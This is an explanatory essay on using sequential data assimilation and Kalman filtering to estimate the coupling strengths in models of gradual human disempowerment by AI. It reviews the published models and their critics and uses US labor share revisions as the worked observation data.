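# Sequential data assimilation for societal models of AI's effects

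## What data assimilation is and why it might be applied to AI's effects on society

Data assimilation keeps a running model close to the system it represents. An analyst forecasts with the model, waits for new observations, corrects the model by an amount that depends on how uncertain the forecast and the observations are, and forecasts again. Weather services do this every day, and epidemiologists use versions of it to forecast influenza. Ensemble Kalman methods, a family of data assimilation techniques that represent uncertainty with a set of parallel model runs, began in oceanography, and climate modelers now use them to tune model parameters (Gjini, Morzfeld and colleagues, 2025, *The Ensemble Kalman Inversion Race*).

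The same method could in principle work for models of how AI changes a society. Some researchers argue that AI's economic, political and cultural effects might reinforce one another until people lose most of their influence over the institutions they live under. Whether that happens depends on coupling strengths, which measure how much one part of society affects another. One example is how much the political influence of AI firms lowers the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Past data cannot supply these numbers, because no earlier society had AI firms or AI systems of this kind. But relevant new data keeps arriving, such as the labor share figures and lobbying disclosures that come out every quarter in the United States.

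Without a way to use such figures, a modeler has to borrow estimates from other settings. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, models the capacity of human institutions to contest what AI systems recommend. Capacity shrinks each year in proportion to the share of decisions that institutions delegate, and Sahoo sets the rate at 8% a year under full delegation. In support, Sahoo cites older studies of organizations and of people working with AI, which report losses of 5–15% of operational knowledge per task cycle after outsourcing, or 10–15% of skill per month under reliance on AI. Neither is a yearly rate for a government (a loss of 10% a month would compound to about 72% a year). Sahoo's sensitivity analysis varies the rate from 3% to 15%. Under full delegation, and ignoring a further term for disuse,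 capacity would halve in about 23 years at the lowest rate and about 4 years at the highest. Sahoo's headline estimate of 18 years to irreversibility, give or take 3, looks more precise than that range allows, and the model has no step for narrowing the range as evidence comes in.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) named the hypothesis and gives its fullest statement. It contrasts the hypothesis with the more familiar scenario of an AI system abruptly seizing control. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, because firms need workers, states need taxpayers and officials, and cultures need people to make things and pass them on. If AI replaces human labor and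 thought in these roles, the systems no longer need people, and the explicit controls weaken too.

In the economy, workers lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material increasingly determines which ideas and habits spread. In politics, a state run largely by AI may work efficiently but have less and less reason to answer to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that these effects may reinforce one another, since economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural change alters economic and political behavior. They fear an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, reached without any single step that looks catastrophic. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a conference version, presents the case to machine learning researchers.

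An obvious answer is that one system will correct another. For example, the state can tax and regulate an economy that stops serving people. In a February 2025 post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit grants that each such correction is reasonable taken alone. But he objects that reduced reliance on humans affects all the systems at once, so handing the problem from the economy to the state puts more strain on a state that is weakening for the same reason. Whether he is right depends on how strongly the state responds and how much corporate money influences politics. His objection would fail if the response were strong and the influence weak.

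There is some indirect evidence at the level of individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied disempowerment in real conversations with language models. They describe how it could scale up if teams of humans and AI produce work whose values differ from those of human-only teams, and still outcompete them. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from human values. They distinguish their concept of disempowerment from that of Kulveit and colleagues, which they regard as more permanent and structural. A rise in the patterns they measure would therefore not establish that society as a whole had changed.

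Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence, finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and measuring how well interventions work. Coupling strengths matter most for finding the tipping points. In a model with feedback, a disturbance dies out if the couplings are weak but grows if they are strong, so an analyst who does not know the coupling strengths cannot tell which side of the threshold the society is on.

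### Jedlička's critique

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that such scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. His most important criticism for modeling is that, on his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops that reinforce the risk but none that slow it. They treat people as onlookers, he argues, when people could form movements, strike or vote for restrictions. He points to the Luddites, the Swing Riots, the Hollywood writers who bargained over AI in 2023, and reactance, the tendency to push back when a valued freedom seems threatened. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ. The trajectories would therefore branch, and some would still end in disempowerment.

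The charge applies to Sahoo's model. Every term in its equation for human capacity either lowers capacity or leaves it unchanged, so the model assumes decline and leaves only its speed open. The critique is less decisive against the hypothesis itself. Jedlička's historical cases show that people resist disruptive technology, but he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and he says that he offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios.

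Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have answered Jedlička. Their February 2025 post predates his critique by a year and a half, and it deals more with institutions correcting one another than with popular revolt. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit does reject complete technological determinism, arguing that it denies agency and ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. He was responding to a company blog post in favor of speeding up automation, but the remark fits poorly with the label Jedlička gives him.

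A modeler can treat much of the dispute as a question about parameters, for example by including a backlash term, leaving its strength uncertain, and letting observations raise it or push it toward zero. Other parts of the critique are harder to build into a model. Jedlička stresses that predictions about society can change it, as when a rumor of insolvency causes a run on a sound bank. A published estimate that AI firms' political influence was close to a runaway threshold might provoke a countermovement that made the estimate wrong, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather.

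### Forecast, compare, correct

A weather service runs a model of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and during those hours stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites send in readings. The readings leave large gaps and all contain errors, so forecasters cannot just replace the forecast with them. They move the forecast part of the way toward the readings, further where the readings are precise or the forecast is uncertain, and start the next run from there. *Towards Streaming Prediction of Oscillatory Flows* (2025), which applies data assimilation to fluid flow, uses the standard names for the two steps: the forecast step advances the model to the time of the next observation, and the analysis step combines the forecast with the measurements. The current estimate and its uncertainty already contain what earlier data contributed, so the analyst can work in real time without the full history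 of the data, as *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) points out.

The rule for combining the two is Bayes' rule. Write $x$ for the true labor share and $y$ for the published reading:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the forecast, given as a probability for each possible value of the share. The likelihood $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the reading if the true share were $x$, and it depends on the size of the errors in the statistic. Dividing by $p(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Large Population Models* (2025) gives the same rule for the parameters of simulations with many interacting individuals, and notes that the likelihood for such models is typically intractable, so modelers need methods that avoid computing it.

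With one quantity and bell-shaped errors the calculation takes a few lines. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is Bayes' rule for models that are linear and errors that are Gaussian, and under those conditions it is exact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model forecasts a labor share of 53.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and that the statistics office then publishes 52.9% with an error of the same size. The forecast variance $P$ and the observation error variance $R$ are both $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The gain, the fraction of the surprise that the filter passes on to the estimate, is

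$$K = \frac{P}{P+R} = \frac{0.16}{0.32} = 0.5$$

The innovation, or observation minus forecast, is $52.9 - 53.5 = -0.6$. Adding half of it to the forecast gives a new estimate of $53.5 - 0.3 = 53.2$. The new variance is $(1-K)P = 0.08$, so the standard deviation is 0.28.

The formula for the gain follows from asking for the smallest error. Suppose the analyst puts weight $w$ on the reading and $1-w$ on the forecast. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the blend is

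$$(1-w)^2P + w^2R$$

The variance of the combined estimate is 0.16 when $w=0$ or $w=1$, the same as that of either source alone. It is smallest when $w$ equals the gain, $P/(P+R)$, which weights the two sources equally when their variances are equal. If the reading's standard deviation had been 0.8 instead of 0.4, the gain would have been 0.2 and the estimate would have moved only to 53.38.

The new standard deviation does not depend on the reading. If the office had published 50.0%, the filter would have returned 51.75 with the same standard deviation of 0.28, even though a miss of 3.5 points is about six times the size expected from $P$ and $R$ together. The filter assumes that the stated variances are correct. This is a weakness for social statistics, where agencies revise labor share figures after first publication and the true size of the error is uncertain.

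Before the next reading, the uncertainty grows again because the labor share moves for reasons outside the model. If this process noise adds a variance of 0.08 per quarter and the model otherwise carries the share forward unchanged, $P$ returns to 0.16 and the gain stays at one half. Without the process noise, the gain falls to a third at the next reading, then to a quarter, and keeps falling until new data hardly move the estimate.

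### Why parameters are harder than states

The labor share is a state, meaning that it changes as the model runs, and an agency publishes measurements of it. Nobody publishes measurements of a coupling strength, which is a parameter, so it is usually added to the quantities the filter estimates. *Towards Streaming Prediction of Oscillatory Flows* describes this extended state as a way to reduce the model's bias. *Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation for Material Model Characterization in High-Velocity Impact* (2025) uses the same method to infer the properties of a material under impact from how far the back of a plate bulges.

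The correction then reaches the parameter only through its correlation with something observable. Suppose, again for illustration, that each unit of political pull lowers the labor share by $b$ points over the quarter, that pull stands at one unit, and that the best guess for $b$ is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Uncertainty about $b$ then accounts for just 0.01 of the forecast variance of 0.16. A higher $b$ means a lower share, so the covariance between them is $-0.01$, and the gain for the parameter is

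$$K_b = \frac{-0.01}{0.32} \approx -0.03$$

The innovation of $-0.6$ raises the estimate of the coupling strength $b$ from 0.30 to about 0.32, and the estimate's standard deviation falls from 0.100 to 0.098. The reading therefore cuts the uncertainty about $b$ by less than 2%, compared with almost 30% for the labor share.

The estimate of $b$ improves with time because an effect that recurs every quarter accumulates in the level of the labor share, while independent measurement errors do not. But other things lower the labor share too, and a filter with no term for them will include their effect in its estimate of $b$. If the level of pull is also uncertain, a strong coupling with little pull produces the same forecast as a weak coupling with a lot of pull, and labor share data alone cannot separate them. The engineers testing plates can fire another shot under conditions they choose, but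 researchers modeling a society have only one history to work with.

### What exists so far

As of October 2026, no data assimilation system for gradual disempowerment appears to be running. Fujimoto and Benz come closest to calling for one. In a sentence about military AI, they suggest that techniques borrowed from forecasting, or from studies that follow the same subjects over years, could reveal a loss of human control before its most serious effects arrive, but they do not develop the idea.

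Work on indicators has gone further. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) find no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. They propose three based on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can together settle a decision. The metrics are how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can get, and how many of their members are human. They urge governments to track these over time. *Memetic Capture* (2026) offers formulas for an index of human influence on culture. One component is the proportion of curation decisions that humans meaningfully oversee, weighted by each channel's reach. Another compares the diversity of AI-generated culture with a human baseline. Sahoo lists possible indicators for government, including how often officials challenge AI recommendations and how long policy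 experts stay in prevention-focused jobs. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already gathers indicators under the heading of gradual disempowerment but describes no underlying model.

A filter can use an indicator only if someone has specified what value it should take for a given state of society, and with how much error. Coalition size, for example, may be a good measure of power, but it is useless in a filter if nobody can tell whether a reported drop is larger than the noise.

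The closest existing modeling practice is probably the method in *Online Regime-aware Calibration for Black-box Social Simulators via Posterior-assisted Evolutionary Dynamic Optimization* (2026), which adjusts the parameters of social simulators as observations come in. According to the paper, ordinary calibration fits one fixed setting to a whole data series, which can mix periods that worked differently and explain none of them well. The method checks whether new observations remain compatible with the current parameters. If they don't, it marks a new regime and redirects the parameter search. A version for gradual disempowerment that used quarterly labor share data would have only about forty readings per decade to distinguish a new regime from a temporary drop.

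## Writing the societal model in a form that data can correct

Kulveit and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which companies that replace workers with AI gain economic power, use it to shape policy and public opinion in favor of replacement, and so gain still more economic power. No observation could correct that account as it stands, because it doesn't specify the size or timing of these effects. A modeler has to decide which quantities change, how each depends on the others from one quarter to the next, and what a statistics office would publish if the model were right.

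A small model with invented numbers is enough to show the steps. It has two states. The first, $e$, is the number of percentage points by which the labor share has fallen below some baseline. The second, $p$, is an index of AI firms' political pull. With $t$ counting quarters, the state equations are

$$e(t+1) = 0.9\,e(t) + k\,p(t) + w_e(t)$$

$$p(t+1) = 0.8\,p(t) + m\,e(t) + w_p(t)$$

If AI firms had no pull, a tenth of the lost labor share would return each quarter, as wages recovered or displaced workers found other jobs. Pull fades by a fifth each quarter unless something renews it. The coupling strength $k$ is how many points one unit of pull removes from the labor share per quarter. The other coupling, $m$, is how much pull each lost point adds, since income no longer paid as wages can fund lobbying. The $w$ terms are process noise.

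The observation model then links the states to published figures:

$$y_e(t) = s_0 - e(t) + v_e(t), \qquad y_p(t) = c\,p(t) + v_p(t)$$

Here $y_e$ is the published labor share, $s_0$ is the baseline, $y_p$ is a figure such as lobbying expenditure, and $c$ is the number of dollars per unit of pull. The $v$ terms are observation errors. Engineers call the combination of state equations and an observation model a state-space model.

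Each unknown number also needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the modeler believes about it before the data arrive. To keep the arithmetic short, only $k$ has one here. Treating everything else as known makes learning look easier than it would be.

### Where the loop runs away

On the threshold, a disturbance neither grows nor fades, so both states repeat themselves from quarter to quarter. Leaving out the noise and setting $e(t+1)=e(t)$ and $p(t+1)=p(t)$ gives

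$$0.1\,e = k\,p \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\,p = m\,e$$

$$\text{so}\quad km = 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$$

With $m = 0.1$, the loop runs away when $k$ exceeds 0.2, but close to that value disturbances grow or shrink slowly. At $k = 0.19$ a disturbance would take about 50 years to halve, and at $k = 0.21$ it would take about as long to double. Nobody could tell these two societies apart by looking at a chart of the labor share. Even at $k = 0.3$, the doubling time is almost six years.

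Published models also report thresholds, and it is worth checking that they follow from the equations. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model human cognition, the quality of shared data and the capability of AI models. They report a critical level of reliance on AI beyond which the healthy equilibrium loses stability. But their equation for human cognition contains no term for AI capability, and reliance is a number that they set by hand, so the loop they describe never closes. With the linear relations in their simulation, the equilibrium is in fact stable at every level of reliance above zero. It gets worse as reliance rises, but it does not tip over. They locate their threshold by how steeply data quality changes with reliance, which is a weaker property. (They do call the model conceptual and say that it is not quantitatively validated.)

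*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) does include a feedback loop. Displaced workers spend less, weak demand squeezes profit margins, and firms respond by automating faster. Chen derives a threshold for the growth rate of AI capability, above which the labor share collapses. With the paper's parameter values, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.44, and the creation of new jobs would raise it. Yet the paper presents a growth rate of 0.40, which is below that threshold, as an example of the explosive regime. If a data assimilation system used a misplaced threshold, even a good estimate of the coupling strength would be misleading.

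### Why the model needs two kinds of noise

If a new tax law lowers the true labor share, most of the loss carries over to the next quarter, whereas a sampling error in one quarter's statistic doesn't change the society itself. *Statistical Tools for System Dynamics* (Peterson, 1976) explains what goes wrong when a modeler ignores either the real shocks or the measurement errors. System dynamics simulates companies, cities and economies as sets of feedback loops, and its practitioners had mostly chosen parameters by judgment.

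One way to fit such a model is to start it at the first data point and let it run, which assumes there is no process noise. The real system drifts away from any such run, so the parameter value with the smallest error can be completely wrong. Ordinary least squares instead restarts the model at every data point as though the measurements were exact, so each measurement error corrupts the next forecast. Peterson's method restarts the model from the Kalman filter's estimate, which lies between the forecast and the measurement, and searches for the parameter values that make the whole series of measurements most likely.

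Peterson tested his program, GPSIE, under conditions in which simpler methods had failed. Peter Senge had generated artificial data from a model of market growth with nine state variables and tried to recover its 13 parameters. Least squares worked well when the data contained only process noise, but badly once Senge added 10% measurement error. For a coefficient with a true value of 0.124, least squares gave an estimate of −0.146, which has the wrong sign. GPSIE gave 0.1245 and came within a few percent of the true values of the other parameters that Peterson lists.

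This is good evidence for the estimator, but the data came from the same model that GPSIE was fitting, so the equations were correct by construction, an advantage no modeler of a real society has. *Schweppe Statistics*, a help page for the system dynamics program Vensim, still recommends Peterson's account of the method.

### One update of k, and the 95 after it

Suppose that the prior for $k$ has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that $e(t)$ and $p(t)$ are known, with $p = 2$. The model then forecasts that pull will remove $0.10 \times 2 = 0.2$ points from the labor share this quarter. The observed effect, meaning the new loss minus the $0.9\,e(t)$ carried over, turns out to be 0.6 points. Process noise and observation error together have a variance of 0.16. The gain for $k$ is the covariance between $k$ and the forecast, divided by the total variance of the innovation:

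$$K = \frac{2 \times 0.01}{2^2 \times 0.01 + 0.16} = \frac{0.02}{0.20} = 0.1$$

The innovation is 0.4, so the mean moves from 0.10 to 0.14. The variance falls from 0.010 to $(1 - 0.1 \times 2) \times 0.010 = 0.008$, giving a standard deviation of 0.089. The estimate is slightly more precise, and its mean is closer to the threshold of 0.2, so the probability that $k$ exceeds the threshold rises from 16% to 25%.

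It takes many such quarters to pin $k$ down. Precision, the inverse of the variance, simply adds up. The prior contributes $1/0.10^2 = 100$, and each quarter contributes $2^2/0.16 = 25$. A standard deviation of 0.02, which would put an estimate of 0.14 three standard deviations below the threshold, needs a precision of 2,500:

$$100 + 25n = 2500 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 96$$

That is 24 years of quarterly data. A standard deviation of 0.04 takes only 21 quarters, so the early years are far from useless.

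The figure of 96 quarters depends heavily on $p$, because the information in each reading grows with the square of the pull. The same precision would take 24 quarters with a pull of 4 and 384 with a pull of 1. Learning is therefore slowest while AI firms have little influence, which is presumably also when a correction would be easiest. The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that errors are independent from quarter to quarter and that $k$ stays constant. If $k$ drifts, old readings become less useful. An ensemble filter can drop the assumption that $e$ and $p$ are known, but learning is then slower.

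### Choices that limit later learning

Some decisions made when writing the model, such as the scale of $p$, make information permanently unrecoverable. Political pull has no natural unit, so a modeler could double every value of the index, halve $k$ and double $m$, and every forecast of the labor share would stay the same. A threshold of $k = 0.2$ means nothing until the modeler fixes the unit, for instance by defining one unit of pull as the level of AI firms' lobbying in a base year. That definition then has to stay the same, or a change in the index will look like a change in society.

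The two couplings also have a habit of appearing only as a product. Without noise, eliminating $p$ from the state equations leaves

$$e(t+2) = 1.7\,e(t+1) - (0.72 - km)\,e(t)$$

Labor share data alone can therefore inform $km$ but can never separate $k$ from $m$. Peterson explains that the likelihood, plotted over the possible parameter values, is flat in the directions about which the data contain no information. Here it is flat along the curve on which $km$ is constant, and more labor share data would not change that. The product is enough to judge whether the loop runs away, but choosing a policy requires separate values, because limits on lobbying would act on $m$ while stronger labor protections would act on $k$. Separating them requires a second indicator that tracks pull, with a known error.

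*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) argues that modelers who simulate individual workers and firms often overlook the choice of which statistics to match, although it strongly influences which parameters they can identify. For example, matching a labor market model only to unemployment and wages may leave the intensity of job search undetermined. Data on how long people search and how fast vacancies fill would help modelers estimate it.

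The number of possible couplings grows faster than the number of states. Two states have two possible couplings, one in each direction, which form one feedback loop. Adding public reliance on AI for information as a third state raises the totals to six couplings and five loops. The labor share then responds to both pull and reliance. If these two always rose and fell together, the data could reveal only their combined effect. With a correlation of 0.9 (measured from zero, since the equations have no constant term) and little prior knowledge of the second coupling, the data needed increases from 96 quarters to about 500.

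If the modeler sets most of the six couplings to zero, the filter cannot restore them, even if the data strongly support them. This is why the earlier complaint that models of disempowerment contain no popular backlash is serious. Peterson's partial solution is to write the model as a weighted blend of two rival structures and estimate the weight like any other parameter. The modeler still has to think of both structures, and the weight adds one more number to estimate from the same short series.

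### Where priors can come from and how to record them

According to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, modelers usually take a parameter directly from data when they can, or else rely on earlier estimates or expert knowledge, and they fit whatever is left. $k$ cannot be measured directly, and earlier estimates exist only for parts of the chain, such as how lobbying by other industries changed tax or labor law, and how such laws changed wages. A modeler can multiply these effects together and then widen the uncertainty around the result, because AI firms may differ from tobacco companies or banks.

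Experts will probably give better answers about things they can picture. Few people have an opinion about $k$, but a labor economist might be willing to estimate how far the labor share would fall over five years if AI firms' lobbying doubled. The modeler can then find the values of $k$ that match that estimate.

Chen's paper is a useful starting point for the record because it lists a source next to each parameter value. It also shows where such records tend to be thin. The crisis result depends on the strength of the demand feedback, but the source for that value is listed only as "calibrated". Chen adds in the text that it matches the speed of labor share declines in past episodes of rapid automation. Other values are deliberately pessimistic because the aim is a stress test. For example, Chen assumes that owners of capital spend 15% of their income, although empirical estimates run from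 30% to 40%. That is legitimate in a stress test, but copying the value into a prior would introduce a bias. A record should therefore indicate whether each value is a best guess or a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

The modeler should also record which data went into the prior, and up to what date. If a modeler sets the prior for $k$ after studying labor share figures through 2026 and then feeds the same figures to the filter, those figures count twice.

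It helps to run the model on draws from the priors alone before the first update. Chen ran 2,000 such draws, sampling all parameters together. In the median draw, new jobs absorbed the displaced workers, and about 14% of draws ended in a demand shortfall of more than 30%. The 14% reflects the ranges Chen chose, because the draws had not yet been weighted by later data. In the two-variable model, the prior gives a 16% chance that the loop is already past its threshold and another 16% chance that $k$ is negative, which would mean that pull raises the labor share. A modeler who finds either figure absurd should change the prior before seeing the results of the update.

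The width of the prior matters most at the start. If its standard deviation had been 0.20 instead of 0.10, the same reading of 0.6 would have moved the estimate of $k$ to 0.20, the threshold, instead of 0.14. But the estimate's standard deviation would take 99 quarters to fall to 0.02, only slightly longer than with the narrower prior.

### Earlier attempts to fit societal models to data

World3 is the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that warned of a collapse in population and industry. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight data series, most of them 50 years long. Total error was 18% lower than in the model's business-as-usual scenario, although the error for human welfare doubled. Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The average lifetime of industrial capital rose from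 2 years to 15. The labor force participation fraction rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people available to work. A prior that ruled out values above 1 would have prevented this, but the underlying misfit would probably have distorted some other parameter instead.

Nebel and colleagues' procedure compares the data with one uninterrupted run of the model, the approach Peterson had warned about for systems with process noise. It also returns a single best set of parameters, with no measure of their uncertainty. Starting the search from different values for the initial stock of resources gave different answers, and they accept that they may have found only a local optimum. That stock strongly affects whether the simulated collapse comes from depletion or from pollution. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, had already noted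 that the model's assumptions about resources and persistent pollution are hard to test with available data, and Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption and atmospheric CO2 as stand-ins. They found overshoot and collapse in every variant they tried, but all of those variants share World3's equations, so their agreement is weak evidence that the equations are right.

The problem of unmeasured states is plainer in *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025), which applies a structural-demographic model that explains unrest by falling relative wages, competition among elites and state finances. Stachowiak and Pasek had no usable figures on elites for the communist period, so they simulated the elite share of the population from wages. The resulting stress index climbs through the 1970s and 1980s and peaks as the communist regime falls, but the simulated elite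 share reaches 93% of the population. For recent decades, it also disagrees badly with the share counted directly from pay statistics.

Part of the trouble is a mobility parameter. The earlier work they followed had used both 0.002 and 0.1 for it, with little explanation. In one comparison, the smaller value makes the elite share grow by 3% over 25 years and the larger value makes it quadruple. Stachowiak and Pasek show that no later rescaling can remove the difference, because the parameter multiplies the accumulated change but not the starting level. They suggest a correction that keeps the share between 0 and 100%, but they prefer to reinterpret the variable as accumulated resentment over pay. This may be closer to what drove events, but nobody has measured resentment over that period, so it would no longer be possible to make the one comparison that exposed the model's error.

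Agent-based models, which simulate many separate households or firms, have the best forecasting record of these precedents. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that a model of the British economy forecast the recession in the second quarter of 2020 more accurately than most public and private institutions, and before the official figures came out. Another model, which represents Austria's economy at full scale, was competitive with standard statistical and macroeconomic models at forecasting data it had not been fitted to.

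These results depend heavily on detailed starting data. The British team also used the government's actual lockdown restrictions as inputs and took changes in consumption from another economist's educated guesses. They did not have to estimate an unknown feedback strength from a few decades of aggregate data. Other researchers have used ensemble Kalman filters to study inequality and particle filters to study financial markets, but Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona consider this literature too immature to support general guidelines. They conjecture that filters work best when only aggregate data are available, as with the labor share.

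## Labor share as an observation: definitions, revisions and size of error

The two-variable model used an invented error for the published labor share. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the real series, and its recent revisions to first figures have been about as large as the labor share's quarterly changes. Economists also disagree about why the share has fallen and how to define it, and the choice of definition affects the size of the measured fall.

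### How BLS computes the labor share

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), a regular news release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), contains the most quoted labor share figure, which covers the nonfarm business sector. It is the compensation of workers (wages, benefits and employers' payroll taxes) as a percentage of the sector's output. The sector accounts for about 76% of GDP and excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the housing that owners in effect rent to themselves. BLS takes most of the data from the national accounts, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles.

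The self-employed are a problem because their income mixes pay for work with a return on what they own. BLS cannot observe the split, so it assumes that proprietors earn the same hourly compensation as employees in the same sector. Write $C$ for employees' compensation, $H_e$ and $H_p$ for the hours of employees and proprietors, and $Y$ for output in current dollars. The labor share is then

$$s = \frac{C + (C/H_e)\,H_p}{Y} = \frac{C}{Y}\left(1 + \frac{H_p}{H_e}\right)$$

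Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees receive 49 of every 100 dollars of output and that proprietors work 8 hours for every 100 hours employees work. The published share would be $49 \times 1.08 = 52.9\%$. If proprietors' hours fell to 7 per 100 and nothing else changed, the published share would drop to 52.4%, and a filter would treat that half-point drop as a real loss of income.

### Vintages from March to November 2026

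BLS publishes a preliminary estimate of the labor share about five weeks after a quarter ends and a revised one about a month later. The 2025 government shutdown delayed several releases. Further revisions follow as BEA updates its own data. The table shows each quarter's labor share, in percent, as it stood in successive months of 2026. Asterisks mark values derived from other published figures.

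| Quarter | March | May | June | August | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 53.9* | | | 54.3* | | |
| Q4 2025 | 53.8 | 54.4 | | 54.1* | | |
| Q1 2026 | | 54.1 | 53.7 | 53.6* | | |
| Q2 2026 | | | | 52.9 | 52.8 | 53.0* or more |
| Q3 2026 | | | | | | 53.0 |

Most of the calculated values use the fact that the labor share equals unit labor cost (compensation per unit of real output) divided by the price of output. In August, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had unit labor costs rising at an annual rate of 1.3% in the second quarter and output prices rising at 7.0%. The share therefore changed over the quarter by a factor of

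$$\left(\frac{1.013}{1.070}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.9864$$

Dividing 52.9 by this factor gives 53.6% for the first quarter. The March value for the third quarter of 2025 comes from the growth rates on the *Nonfarm Business Sector* page of FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share for the fourth quarter of 2025 at 53.8%, the lowest value since the series began in 1947. In May it put the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1%, also a record low, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. The higher figure could be a record because the bureau had by then revised the fourth quarter up to 54.4%, a figure that Sethi's *Productivity* takes from Bloomberg.

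That revision can be traced to unit labor costs. Trading Economics' *US Labor Costs Fall Unexpectedly in Q3* reports that on 24 March the estimates of their growth were revised from 2.8% to 4.4% for the fourth quarter and from -1.8% to 1% for the third. If output prices did not change, the two revisions together raise the level of the labor share by 1.1%, or about 0.6 points, which accounts for the whole increase from 53.8 to 54.4. By August about half of that increase had been reversed, because estimated growth in hourly compensation for the fourth quarter had fallen from 6.3% to 3.7%.

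The June revision lowered the first-quarter labor share from 54.1% to 53.7%. Quartz (2026) gives the new figure and links the accompanying productivity revision to weaker GDP growth. But lower real output would have raised the labor share if compensation and prices had not changed, so most of the fall probably came from a downward revision to compensation.

The same thing happened in November. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts the labor share at 53.0% in the third quarter, again the lowest in the series, although the September estimate for the second quarter was 52.8%. The second-quarter estimate must therefore have been revised up to at least 53.0%, probably because of the annual update of the national accounts that BEA publishes each September. The revision may have been much larger than 0.2 points. Unit labor costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in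 the third quarter, so if output prices rose at an annual rate of, say, 3%, the second-quarter estimate would now be about 53.5%.

Subtracting the 52.8 published in September from the 53.0 published in November suggests that the labor share rose by 0.2 points, but in the November data it was flat or falling. A filter has to compare figures from the same vintage or model the revisions explicitly.

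### How large an error to assume

Three quarters have both a first figure and a directly reported revision. The revisions are +0.6, −0.4 and −0.1 points. Their root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 + 0.16 + 0.01}{3}} \approx 0.42$$

In the August vintage, the four quarterly changes up to the second quarter of 2026 averaged 0.45 points in size. A first figure is therefore about as likely to reflect the statistical process as the economy, at least over one quarter.

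A standard deviation of 0.4 points, or a variance of 0.16, is a defensible starting value for the observation error of a first release, but it rests on only three revisions. If revisions were independent and normally distributed, those three would be compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.24 to 1.6 points. The 2026 sample may also be unusual, given the shutdown and the rapid price changes. BLS has published the series for decades, so a modeler could get a much better estimate by collecting old releases and computing the revisions for each quarter. Even then, revisions measure only the errors that an agency eventually corrects, so they would miss any error from the assumption about proprietors' pay, which stays in every vintage.

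Section 2 estimated that it would take 96 quarters of data to determine $k$, assuming that observation error and process noise had a combined variance of 0.16. If observation error alone has a variance of 0.16 and process noise adds another 0.08, each quarter contributes $2^2/0.24 \approx 16.7$ units of precision instead of 25. Determining $k$ would then take 144 quarters, or 36 years.

### Errors that several years share

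The standard formulas also assume that each quarter's error is independent of the last one's, but a single revision can shift many quarters in the same direction. If BEA learns that employers paid less in one year than early data suggested, the estimated labor share falls in every quarter of that year, and often in later ones too, because BEA extrapolates from the corrected level. In its January 2026 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics incorporated BEA's 2025 annual update, which revised output back to 2020 and opened compensation to revision back to 2018.

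One large correction in that release lowered growth in unit labor costs for the second quarter of 2025 from +1.0% to −2.9%, mainly because hourly compensation was revised down. If prices are unchanged, this lowers the labor share by about half a point in that quarter and in each later quarter, until another revision reverses it.

Some multi-year revisions affect the labor share less. In March, BLS revised hours worked back at least five years, which noticeably changed productivity growth. But hours enter the labor share only through the ratio $H_p/H_e$. For the third quarter of 2025, the revision raised hourly compensation growth by 0.4 percentage points and productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, so unit labor costs hardly changed.

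Errors shared across quarters reduce the information in a long series. If half of the error variance is common to all eight quarters in a series, their average gives about as much information about the level of the labor share as 1.8 independent readings would.

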